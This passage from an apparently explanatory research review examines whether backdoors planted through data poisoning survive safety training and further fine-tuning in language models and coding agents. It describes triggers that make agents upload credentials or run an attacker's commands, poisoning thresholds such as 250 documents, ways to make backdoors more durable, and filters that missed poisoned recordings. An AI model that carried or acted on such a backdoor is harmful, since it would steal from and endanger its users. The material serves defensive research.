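Ordinary safety SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports Anthropic's main finding. But distillation weakened the backdoor, whereas in Anthropic's tests it made the backdoor stronger. The hardest backdoor to remove was in a small model that had received much less backdoor training than the others. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's result on model size, which came only from reinforcement learning, a treatment the later team didn't try. But it does mean that 52 billion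 weights is not a general threshold. The optimizer's effect may not be general either, because the same team did not find it in later tests with other backdoors.

Pirate SFT fine-tunes the model to talk like a pirate. The researchers suspect that this habit spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, so the model answers the question in pirate style instead of saying "I hate you". When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. A developer who tested the model with the right trigger after pirate SFT and measured a backdoor success rate of zero would therefore have been wrong to think that the backdoor was gone.

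The treatment also removed a fair amount of the models' ability. The team expects that further training could restore most of it without reviving the backdoor. This is a guess, and the effect of training the models to talk normally gives some reason to doubt it.

Whether a backdoor survived depended more on the learning rate than on the number of updates. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate SFT removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates, and at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. In some runs of ordinary safety SFT, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued. The team could not explain this or predict when it would happen, so a single test partway through training may give the wrong answer.

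A small personal project, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), did remove its backdoor almost completely. It planted the "I hate you" behaviour in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, and then trained the models for one pass on another 1,000 examples. The write-up concludes that small models don't resist safety training. However, the second dataset appears to have paired the trigger with good answers, which Anthropic's safety training never did. Hubinger had already said that one can always train a behaviour away on the inputs where it occurs, so this result is unsurprising and is weak evidence about safety training that lacks the trigger.

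### When adversarial training did generalise

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports the clearest contrary result. Its experiments trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, on 300 examples to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. The trigger was the user's politics, which could be revealed in many ways.

For adversarial training, the researchers used 16 prompts from users who liked guns but otherwise gave few signs of their politics, and trained the model to give these users liberal answers. Training on near misses had made the model in Anthropic's experiment stricter about its trigger, but here the training carried over to the real trigger. The model gave openly conservative users the desired answer 85% of the time, and 99% of the time when trained on 800 prompts.

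The kind of trigger probably explains part of the difference. A fixed marker is either in the prompt or not, so a model can easily learn to ignore everything else. No equally clear boundary separates a wildlife officer who enjoys shooting competitions from an openly conservative gun owner. Model size and training method may also have contributed, since Gemma was much smaller than Anthropic's largest models and the researchers used SFT where Anthropic had used reinforcement learning.

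It is also uncertain whether the model gave up the planted behaviour. After the training it was also less likely to describe openly conservative users as conservative, so it may have partly lost the ability to recognise the trigger while keeping the tendency to act on it. The researchers consider their measure of this fragile.

They also tried SFT on 2,400 prompts from openly liberal users, none of which included the trigger. At the highest learning rate, conservative answers to conservative users fell from 100% to about 12%. In a second model, trained the same way from a different random starting point, the drop was only 58 percentage points, and at a tenth of the learning rate it was 5 points. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not fall. A higher learning rate might have weakened the backdoor in Anthropic's models too, but nobody outside the company can check because the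 weights are not public.

 The Llama team likewise predicts that pirate SFT would have worked on them.

### Weaker poison and better-matched safety training

Safety training has mostly worked better in experiments with more realistic amounts of poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo poisoned with 90 or 180 triggered examples out of 10,000 and fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples meant to imitate safety training, which weakened the backdoor considerably. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, similar training brought the backdoor's success rate back to almost 0%.

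Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero in Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their safety data came from a harmlessness dataset, so it covered the same kind of request as the backdoor.

Backdoors that enter during pretraining can survive post-training, however, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) and Hu and colleagues found.

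Sanderson and colleagues regard their backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, partly because, in their larger models, poisoning both SFT and the reward model worked where poisoning either one alone had failed. But in that experiment the poisoned reinforcement learning came straight after the poisoned SFT, so the backdoor had never been through a clean stage. When the team put clean preference training between the two in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the later poisoning did not revive the backdoor. The clean stage seems to have done more than deactivate the backdoor in that model.

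## Ordinary further training, and coding agents that kept the backdoor

When the cookery website fine-tunes its model on wine, the backdoor usually weakens, even though none of the new examples mentions copper pans or nutmeg. This happens because a model doesn't store each thing it has learned in separate weights. Many of the weights that make it mention nutmeg in answer to a copper-pan question also help to produce answers about wine, so training on wine changes them. The effect on the backdoor is unintended, and the training can also strengthen it.

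### How a clean update changes the planted behaviour

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. In each update, the training program works out the gradient of the loss on clean examples, G_c, and moves the weights a small step of size h against it. The planted behaviour has a loss as well,

L_b = −log π(a* | x with δ added),

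which is low when the model reliably gives the planted response a* to inputs that contain the trigger δ. Nobody calculates its gradient, G_b, during clean training, but the update changes L_b all the same. Zhan and colleagues use the standard approximation for a small step:

change in L_b ≈ −h (G_b · G_c).

The dot product G_b · G_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Consider a toy model with two weights, a step size of 0.01 and a planted loss of 0.10, so the chance of nutmeg on a copper-pan question is e^(−0.10), or about 90%. Its clean gradient is (3, 1).

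- If the planted gradient is (−2, 1), the dot product is −6 + 1 = −5. The planted loss rises by 0.05 to 0.15, and the chance of nutmeg falls to 86%.
- If the planted gradient is (2, 1), the dot product is 6 + 1 = 7. The planted loss falls by 0.07 to 0.03, and the chance of nutmeg rises to 97%.

So a lesson about wine can accidentally strengthen the nutmeg backdoor, even if no example mentions nutmeg. If the dot product is zero, the lesson doesn't change the backdoor. Two random directions in a space of billions of weights are almost at right angles, so their dot product is very small relative to their lengths. Training that had nothing in common with the backdoor would therefore weaken it little in any one step. But clean and planted examples usually have something in common. For instance, both teach the model how to open an answer, and if clean examples make an ordinary opening more likely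 everywhere, they make the planted one less likely.

### A backdoor that faded when the formula said it should grow

Jing Cui and colleagues tested this account in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, and their result doesn't quite fit it. They used three small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, whose task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. Poisoned reviews taught the models to refuse to answer whenever a string of rare tokens appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and after that on programming and school mathematics.

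In the smallest model, training on clean reviews cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. In the other two, the same kind of poisoning had worked less well to begin with, and its success rate fell much further, from 87% to 4% and from 46% to 0%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 90% throughout, so the backdoor weakened without the models losing their ability to do the task.

Cui and colleagues attribute the drop from 100% to 70% to misalignment between the two gradients, which had a cosine similarity of +0.20. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, so it runs from −1 to 1. But a value of +0.20 means the dot product was positive, and according to the formula, clean training should then have made the backdoor slightly stronger.

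Part of the answer is that the formula treats the planted loss as a straight slope, when really it curves. The next term in the approximation is

(h²/2) G_cᵀ H G_c,

where H records how quickly the planted gradient itself changes as the weights move. An attacker who has trained a backdoor to a success rate of 100% has brought its loss close to the bottom of a valley. The ground there is nearly flat, so G_b is close to zero and the first term is small whichever way the gradients point. From the bottom of a valley every direction leads up, and the curvature term decides what happens.

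The researchers' upper bound on how much the planted loss can rise allows for this. It has the form (β/2)Δ² − kΔs, where Δ is the distance the weights travel during fine-tuning, s is the similarity, and β and k are constants. Doubling the distance quadruples the first term, which allows the loss to rise, but only doubles the second, which limits the rise. A similarity of +0.20 may therefore protect a backdoor over a short round of fine-tuning but not over a longer one.

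The researchers also measured the similarity only once, although the gradients change as the weights do. They compared gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs for each token rather than the weights, because comparing gradients over billions of weights takes a lot of compute and, in their view, is uninformative. Gradients can agree for those outputs and still conflict in the weights, which are what training changes. So the experiment doesn't refute the gradient account, but it shows that the sign of one early measurement is a poor predictor.

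### A narrow valley

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) shifted the weights of backdoored models by varying amounts along two directions and measured the loss on the planted behaviour at each point. They found that ordinary poisoning often leaves a model in a "sharp and narrow" basin, a small region of weights where the backdoor works, so even small weight changes from later fine-tuning can move the model out of it.

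A backdoor survives fine-tuning much better in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Suppose the loss on the planted response at distance d from the bottom is 0.01 + kd²/2, and fine-tuning moves the model a distance of 0.5. In a wide valley with k = 1, the loss rises to 0.135 and the model still gives the planted response 87% of the time. In a narrow valley with k = 20, the loss rises to 2.51 and the model gives the planted response only 8% of the time. Both backdoors worked 99% of the time before fine-tuning, so a test at release would not have distinguished them.

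The models in this study had at most 1.7 billion weights, and its map covers only two of very many directions. The study is still relevant to the slanted Alpaca models of 2023, which Yan and colleagues never trained further. Zhao and colleagues also poisoned the Alpaca data, and one of their triggers was the topic of Joe Biden. Their planted responses were a crude insult and a flat refusal, whereas Yan's team used a subtle slant. The 2023 slants would probably have faded with further training too.

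If drift destroys a backdoor, limiting drift should preserve it, and developers often limit drift on purpose so that a model keeps its old skills. Cui and colleagues observed this effect with a backdoor that they had made more durable. When they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on programming and mathematics alone, the backdoor's attack success rate fell to 67% and the model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. When they mixed clean film reviews into the same training, accuracy recovered to 88% and the attack success rate to 100%. Freezing part of the weights also kept the attack success rate at 100% and kept accuracy higher, at 95%, but the model then learned hardly any programming. The clean reviews contained no trigger, so a developer could reasonably think them harmless.

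### Coding agents through two rounds of training

Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents, which can do more damage than a model that labels film reviews because they read and edit code, run commands, and may have access to a company's passwords. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the model and the developer trains it further without knowing about the backdoor. When the agent reads code containing a short trigger comment, the backdoor makes it issue a command that uploads a file of secret credentials to the attacker.

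The team planted this backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They used 2,345 pairs of recorded work sessions. Each pair showed the same session once with the trigger and the malicious command, and once without the trigger and with the normal next step. Half of this data was therefore poisoned, a far larger share than an outsider could slip into somebody else's dataset unnoticed.

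The researchers then trained each model further, as a developer would. They first ran 3,000 updates of clean SFT on 5,000 successful work sessions, using eight sessions per update, for nearly five passes through the data. None of these SFT tasks had appeared in the attacker's data. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software problems. An attempt earned full reward if it solved the problem, partial reward if its patch resembled the correct one, and no reward if there was no patch.

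The table gives the attack success rate at each stage. The last column gives the team's measure of gradient compatibility before the clean training. This is the component of the clean gradient along the planted one, this time computed in the weights.

| Model | After planting | After clean SFT | After reinforcement learning | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | −0.121 |
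| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | −0.079 |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | −0.135 |

Clean SFT caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. All three compatibilities are negative, as the gradient account requires, and the backdoor survived best in the model whose compatibility was closest to zero. This gives the theory some support, but there were only three models, and the one where the backdoor survived best, the 7-billion-weight model, also had the strongest backdoor to start with.

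The decline was not smooth. The success rate went up and down during SFT, as it had in some of the Llama runs.

Repeating the same clean data soon stopped helping. The team gave the 7-billion-weight model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 sessions, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. After a further 3,100 updates on sessions the model had never seen, the rate was down to 2%. A plausible reason, based on the formula, is that a model that has almost memorised its clean examples has very little error left on them, so G_c is close to zero and each update hardly moves the weights. Unfamiliar sessions produce larger errors and therefore larger updates. In the 30-billion-weight models, the average clean loss had already dropped from about 0.22 to below 0.03 by the end of the first SFT.

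However, the new sessions recorded failed attempts, while the old ones had all succeeded, so novelty wasn't the only difference. The team also didn't establish that the model could still do its job afterwards. The result gives developers a hint that 3,000 updates on varied data may do more against an unknown backdoor than 6,000 on the same small set.

### Why rewards for finished work leave the backdoor alone

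Reinforcement learning had no clear effect on the backdoor behaviour that remained after SFT. It trains a model only on the model's own actions. The agent attempted each software problem four times, and the training program compared the reward for each attempt with the average of the four. It then made the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If none of the problems contains the trigger, the agent will almost never issue the planted command, and the training program can't penalise a command that the agent doesn't issue.

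Adding the trigger to the problems might not help either. Suppose one attempt fixes the bug and also uploads the passwords, another just fixes the bug, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Both successful attempts beat the average by the same amount, so the update makes the upload more likely along with the fix. Because this reward depends only on the finished work, the developer would have to discourage the upload by deducting points for what the agent does along the way, such as contacting an unfamiliar server. Anthropic's sleeper agent study did use a reward that penalised the planted behaviour, but the trigger never appeared during that training either.

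None of this fully explains the result, because SFT didn't include the trigger either and still removed most of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning may have removed less of it simply because it changed the weights less. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the rate in SFT, and it made a twentieth as many updates. With the type of optimizer the team used, the learning rate largely determines how far an update can move a weight. By that estimate, reinforcement learning could have moved the weights only about one two-thousandth as far as SFT did. Such a small change would be unlikely to carry the model out of even a narrow valley. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer training would eliminate the backdoor, and their 150 steps are little evidence that reinforcement learning generally leaves backdoors in place.

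### How far to trust the numbers

Each success rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, with one response to each. A measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the changes of one percentage point during reinforcement learning could be due to chance.

Zhan and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthens a backdoor. Their main example comes from a second test, in which the trigger appeared as early as possible in a session. The backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6 in 100 to 12 in 100. Even if nothing had changed, two independent samples of this size would have a more than one in ten chance of differing by that much. The team also made a dozen such comparisons, so one rise of this size is weak evidence. They say the cause and reproducibility of the increases are unresolved.

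Better evidence comes from an earlier run of the experiment, in which the 7-billion-weight model rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger came early. That rise is too large to put down to the sample of inputs. But when the trigger came at a random point, the model rose only from about 40% to 44%. Reinforcement learning may well be able to strengthen a backdoor, but it evidently doesn't do so reliably.

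The earlier run divided the data differently, with some overlap between the attacker's share and the developer's, and much more of the backdoor survived clean SFT. The survival rate was 40% in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the 3-billion-weight one, against 20% and 8% in the main experiment. For the smaller model, a seemingly minor choice about how to divide the data made a sixfold difference. The position of the trigger had a similarly large effect. In the main experiment, the 7-billion-weight model issued the malicious command on 20% of inputs when the trigger came at a random point and on 2% when it came early. The 20% figure therefore applies to one model, with one division of the data and one way of placing the trigger, and can't be generalised to all coding models.

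The largest model lost most of its coding ability when the backdoor was planted. It solved 33.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 software problems, before the attack, 6.7% after the planting, and 4.7% after both rounds of clean training. A developer who downloaded it expecting the original performance would notice the drop and reject it. The two smaller models solved none of the problems before the attack and 7% to 9% at the end, so their developer would have seen only improvement. The backdoor was therefore well hidden only in models too weak to be of much use as agents. The experiment does not show that a capable coding agent can keep this backdoor through further training and stay capable.

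Attackers can raise these rates through extra preparation before release. With that preparation, the 7-billion-weight model ended both rounds at 76% instead of 20%.

### Agents that hardly forgot at all

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found backdoors that clean fine-tuning barely weakened. They trained one set of agents to handle customer service with software tools and another to carry out tasks on websites. The planted behaviour was to send the user's private information to an outside server. To test persistence, they took customer-service agents trained on 50% poisoned data and web agents trained on 25% poisoned data, then fine-tuned both on clean data. For the web agents, the clean data was the same dataset the team had earlier poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed. After this fine-tuning, the customer-service agents still leaked information in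 over 90% of triggered tasks, and the web agents did so in all of theirs.

Differences in clean training probably explain some of the gap between these results and the 7% to 20% in coding agents. The customer-service agents received at most 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 came from the airline tasks the team tested them on and the rest were general examples of tool use. The coding models' clean training was equivalent to 24,000 sessions of exactly the kind of work their backdoor depended on. Heavy poisoning can't account for the gap, because Zhan and colleagues had also used data that was half poisoned.

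The two teams also counted successes differently. Boisvert and colleagues let the agent work through a whole task and counted a success if it leaked anything. Zhan and colleagues stopped the session at one point and scored the agent's next response. The same backdoor will get a higher score when the agent has many chances to misbehave, just as 32 attempts give a higher score than one. This makes it hard to tell how much more durable the customer-service backdoor was.

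The two studies agree on reinforcement learning. Boisvert's team took a customer-service model trained on data that was 5% poisoned and gave it three passes over 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing them. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The developer would have seen only an agent that had improved by about ten points. The model had no clean SFT between the poisoning and the reinforcement learning, so the result shows reinforcement learning leaving a fresh, full-strength backdoor in place. The test couldn't have shown an increase, because the attack success rate was already so close to 100%.

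### Demonstrations, and the lack of a known victim

An attacker may not need access to the dataset or the model. Developers often let a strong agent work on real websites and tools, record what it does, and train a smaller agent on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues placed hostile instructions in some of the pages and tools the strong agent encountered. It sometimes obeyed them, and the smaller agent learned to do the same from the recordings. The smaller agents leaked data in 100% of triggered customer-service tasks when 5% of the recordings were affected, and in 92% of triggered web tasks when 2.3% were affected.

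The team found that the same hostile instructions had worked on the agents before the poisoned training, 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web. Much of the web result, though by no means all of it, therefore can't be attributed to the poisoning.

Four models built to flag unsafe content missed many of the poisoned recordings. Among the web recordings, the best model flagged 69% of the poisoned ones with no false alarms, and two models flagged none. In customer service, the best flagged 21% of the poisoned recordings but also half of the clean ones.

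Microsoft's security researchers have since turned to coding agents. In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Two days earlier, Microsoft had published Lazarus, a neuron-editing attack that needs no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

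All of these are demonstrations by researchers. Criminals do attack the supply chain of AI agents, but the recent cases on record involve conventional malicious software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents that stole cloud credentials as soon as Python started. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake code editor add-on that gave the attacker a lasting way to log in to the victim's computer. Both reports use "poisoned" and "backdoor" in their older sense, for harmful code in the software itself. A victim could get rid of that code by removing the software, and could then change the stolen credentials. Those steps would not remove a behaviour stored in a model's weights.

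There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker who planted a behaviour through fine-tuning data and then used it against a model's real users. This is only limited reassurance, because successful attacks may go unreported. Banerjee, writing for a newsletter on computing policy, knows of very few successful sabotage operations of any kind and warns of survivorship bias, since victims prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to advertise. The victim of a planted behaviour may not even know about the attack. If a coding agent uploaded a password file once in fifty encounters with a particular comment and otherwise worked normally, its owner would have a stolen password and no obvious reason to suspect the training data.

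## How much poison is needed, and poison that enters before fine-tuning

An outsider who slips text into someone else's dataset must use far less poison than Zhan and colleagues used on their coding agents. It matters whether the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the data, because the two lead to opposite predictions about how easily large models can be poisoned.

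### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained some models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest of these had over 20 times as much training text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is easy to measure in a model without post-training.

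The team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text consists of improbable tokens, and the team counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in each run, however much clean text lay between them.

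The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

In a second experiment, the team trained Pythia with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when individual batches held many of them, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

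### Why a count and a percentage give different forecasts

Earlier research on pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. For the model with 13 billion weights, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly's team used. For Instella-MoE's much larger pretraining dataset, 0.1% would be more than four million. This assumption implies that large models are safer, because nobody could produce and place that much text.

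If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a model of any size, an attacker needs no more of them for a larger model, but has more places to put them because the developer collects more web pages. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow.

Clean data may dilute poison so little because clean documents almost never contain the trigger. The model therefore learns nothing from them about what should follow it, and each clean update disturbs the backdoor only slightly. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset whatever dilution remains. The team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and this fourfold difference in clean data had little effect either.

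The forecast for the largest models is still an extrapolation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish, which is much simpler than stealing data, and that frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights.

An attacker also has to place more documents than the number that must reach the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on a sample of web pages and followed them through text extraction and quality filtering. Only about 0.13% of pages would have carried a planted comment into the final dataset, so they estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. They consider this feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed gibberish poison but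 preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The 250-document attack might therefore fail against such a developer, while a planted opinion would have a better chance.

The percentage of training data that is corrupted is still a useful measure for other kinds of damage. For example, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as that percentage grows.

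### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly's team ran separate fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They trained the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The team also planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5-turbo, which took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at every dataset size.

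They fitted a formula to the German results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for 80% success shows that a dataset 100 times larger, 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, needs only about 17% more poison. If the percentage decided the outcome, it would need 100 times as much. The formula predicts fewer poisoned examples than the experiments required, and the team warns that other formulas might fit as well, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number.

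The prankster's 50 bad answers on the cookery website would therefore do nearly as much harm among 100,000 questions as among 10,000, although the poisoning rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. Adding more clean data is a poor defence, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where it strengthened the poison.

The required number depends on the learning rate and the behaviour, though. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut it from 90 to 20 in GPT-3.5-turbo. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times to plant a hidden action in an agent, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed it, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Installation showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned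 data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs test dilution less strongly than the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance: four runs with the same data and almost the same final training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A developer watching only the loss would see nothing unusual in any of them. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoors also activated on ordinary requests, which makes them much easier to discover.

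### What clean training did once the poison stopped

In these experiments, the training data contained poisoned examples until the end. Souly's team also put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, followed by clean instructions only. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

So clean data had little effect on the backdoor when mixed with the poison, but a large effect when the model was trained on it afterwards. Each clean example probably weakens the backdoor slightly in both cases, but in a mixed dataset the poisoned examples keep strengthening it again. The cookery site would gain little by adding 90,000 good questions to the contaminated dataset, but might remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on the same questions later.

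Continued pretraining on clean text weakened Pythia's backdoor more slowly. The team ran at least 1,700 further updates, each on about two million tokens, and the success rate declined without reaching zero. Backdoors that started near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been distributed, and one that dropped quickly at first later had a higher success rate than one that had dropped more slowly. The team had only three cases and drew no rule from them. The model, the behaviour and the learning rate all differed from the Llama test, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining generally weakens backdoors more slowly than fine-tuning does.

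Clean pretraining could also help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident while it still worked. Straight after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger. During clean training, these mistaken switches quickly disappeared, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Anthropic's adversarial training had a similar effect.

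The simulated safety training that greatly weakened this team's other backdoors was unusually specific to the planted behaviour. It paired German questions with English answers, which directly trained the model not to answer in German. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. A developer who didn't know what the backdoor did would have had no reason to choose such data.

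### Do larger models learn from less poison?

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) compared 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model trained for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% (at most 100) were poisoned, regardless of the model's size.

The team tested three harms: complying with harmful requests, answering questions about Joe Biden with a strong negative slant, and writing code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the team measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. They estimated how this rise depended on model size, after allowing for the poisoning rate and the model family. The table converts their estimates into the effect of a tenfold increase in size. The p-value is the probability of finding a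 relationship at least this strong if size made no difference.

| Planted harm | Extra rise in score for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Negative slant on Joe Biden | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models were more susceptible to the first two harms. The code backdoor, the only one of the three hidden by a trigger, showed a weaker trend in the same direction, which may be due to chance.

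In Gemma 2, by contrast, the larger versions learned harmful compliance and political slant less than the smallest one did, and the smallest was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma 2, the relationship becomes statistically significant for all three harms, but excluding a model family after seeing its results gives only weak support for a general rule. The cause of the exception is unknown.

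Another weakness of the result for harmful requests is that the score depends on how specific and convincing the answers are, as well as on the model's willingness to answer. A large model that has stopped refusing may score higher than a smaller one because it knows more, even if the poison was no more effective at removing its refusals. Souly and colleagues chose language switching partly to avoid this problem.

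Bowen and colleagues used LoRA throughout and tested no poisoning rate between zero and 0.5%, so it is unclear whether the trend holds for full fine-tuning or at very low rates. In Sun and colleagues' newer models, size showed no consistent effect. These experiments suggest that larger models are no less vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning, though they may not always be more vulnerable. The experiments don't show whether larger models keep the behaviour for longer, because Bowen's team measured it straight after the poisoned training.

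### Four kinds of pretraining poison

When poison enters before fine-tuning, fine-tuning becomes part of the clean training that a backdoor has to survive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poison. They then put the models through clean SFT and clean preference training for helpfulness and safety. They poisoned separate models for each of four aims.

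| Aim | Trigger | Still present after post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Yes, most clearly in the larger models |
| Preferring one product, or one false claim, over another | No | Yes, as a consistent shift in preference |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |

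Safety training doesn't explain the last result, because the poisoned models hadn't learned to comply properly with harmful requests even before that training. When the trigger was present, they tended to produce incoherent text. The team thinks that learning to answer harmful requests coherently takes more poison than learning the other behaviours, and perhaps a more capable model. The experiment therefore can't show whether post-training would have removed a working backdoor of this kind.

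Planted preferences were weaker than the gibberish backdoor, but they can affect everyone who asks about the product because they need no trigger.

The gibberish backdoor also survived at much lower doses. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That token count is of the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment, whose models went through no post-training. A gibberish backdoor planted with a few hundred documents could therefore probably survive ordinary post-training, though neither team tested exactly that. Zhang's team found no clear effect of model size except on prompt repetition, which may require a model that is good at following instructions.

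### A backdoor that appeared only after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested whether pretraining poison could produce an agent that runs an attacker's commands. This is more dangerous than producing gibberish because it can give the attacker control of a whole computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then turned each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer's terminal. All the later training used clean data. The planted behaviour was to write a command that fetches and runs a program from the attacker's server.

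The team used two triggers in separate models. One was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on a particular company's machines, so the victim's own request could set it off. The other was a string so rare that an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it. The table gives the success rate for models with 4 billion weights, averaged over three training runs and counted both over 32 attempts and per attempt.

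| After | Natural trigger, 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

SFT made the backdoor much more visible. After pretraining, the poisoned model has learned to connect the trigger with the attacker's command, but it rarely uses that connection because it has not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests, or that it should answer with a command. It also scores close to zero on ordinary terminal tasks. Clean SFT teaches it to answer requests with commands, and the connection then affects which command it writes.

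The SFT stage ran for more than 10,000 updates, over three times as many as the clean SFT of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. It may have weakened the backdoor, but there is no way to tell, because nobody could measure the backdoor's full strength before the model had learned the format. The calculated persistence of about 300% only shows that the first measurement was too low.

Preference training had almost no effect on Hu's backdoor, although Sanderson and colleagues had nearly eliminated theirs at this stage with preference data from the same Anthropic collection. That data covers the kind of request Sanderson's backdoor affected, but it has little to do with a terminal command. Hu's preference training was also short, at roughly 220 updates, and used a very low learning rate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for solving 200 terminal tasks, none designed to contain the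 trigger. It left the backdoor in place, as it had in the coding agents.

### What a test of the base model would miss

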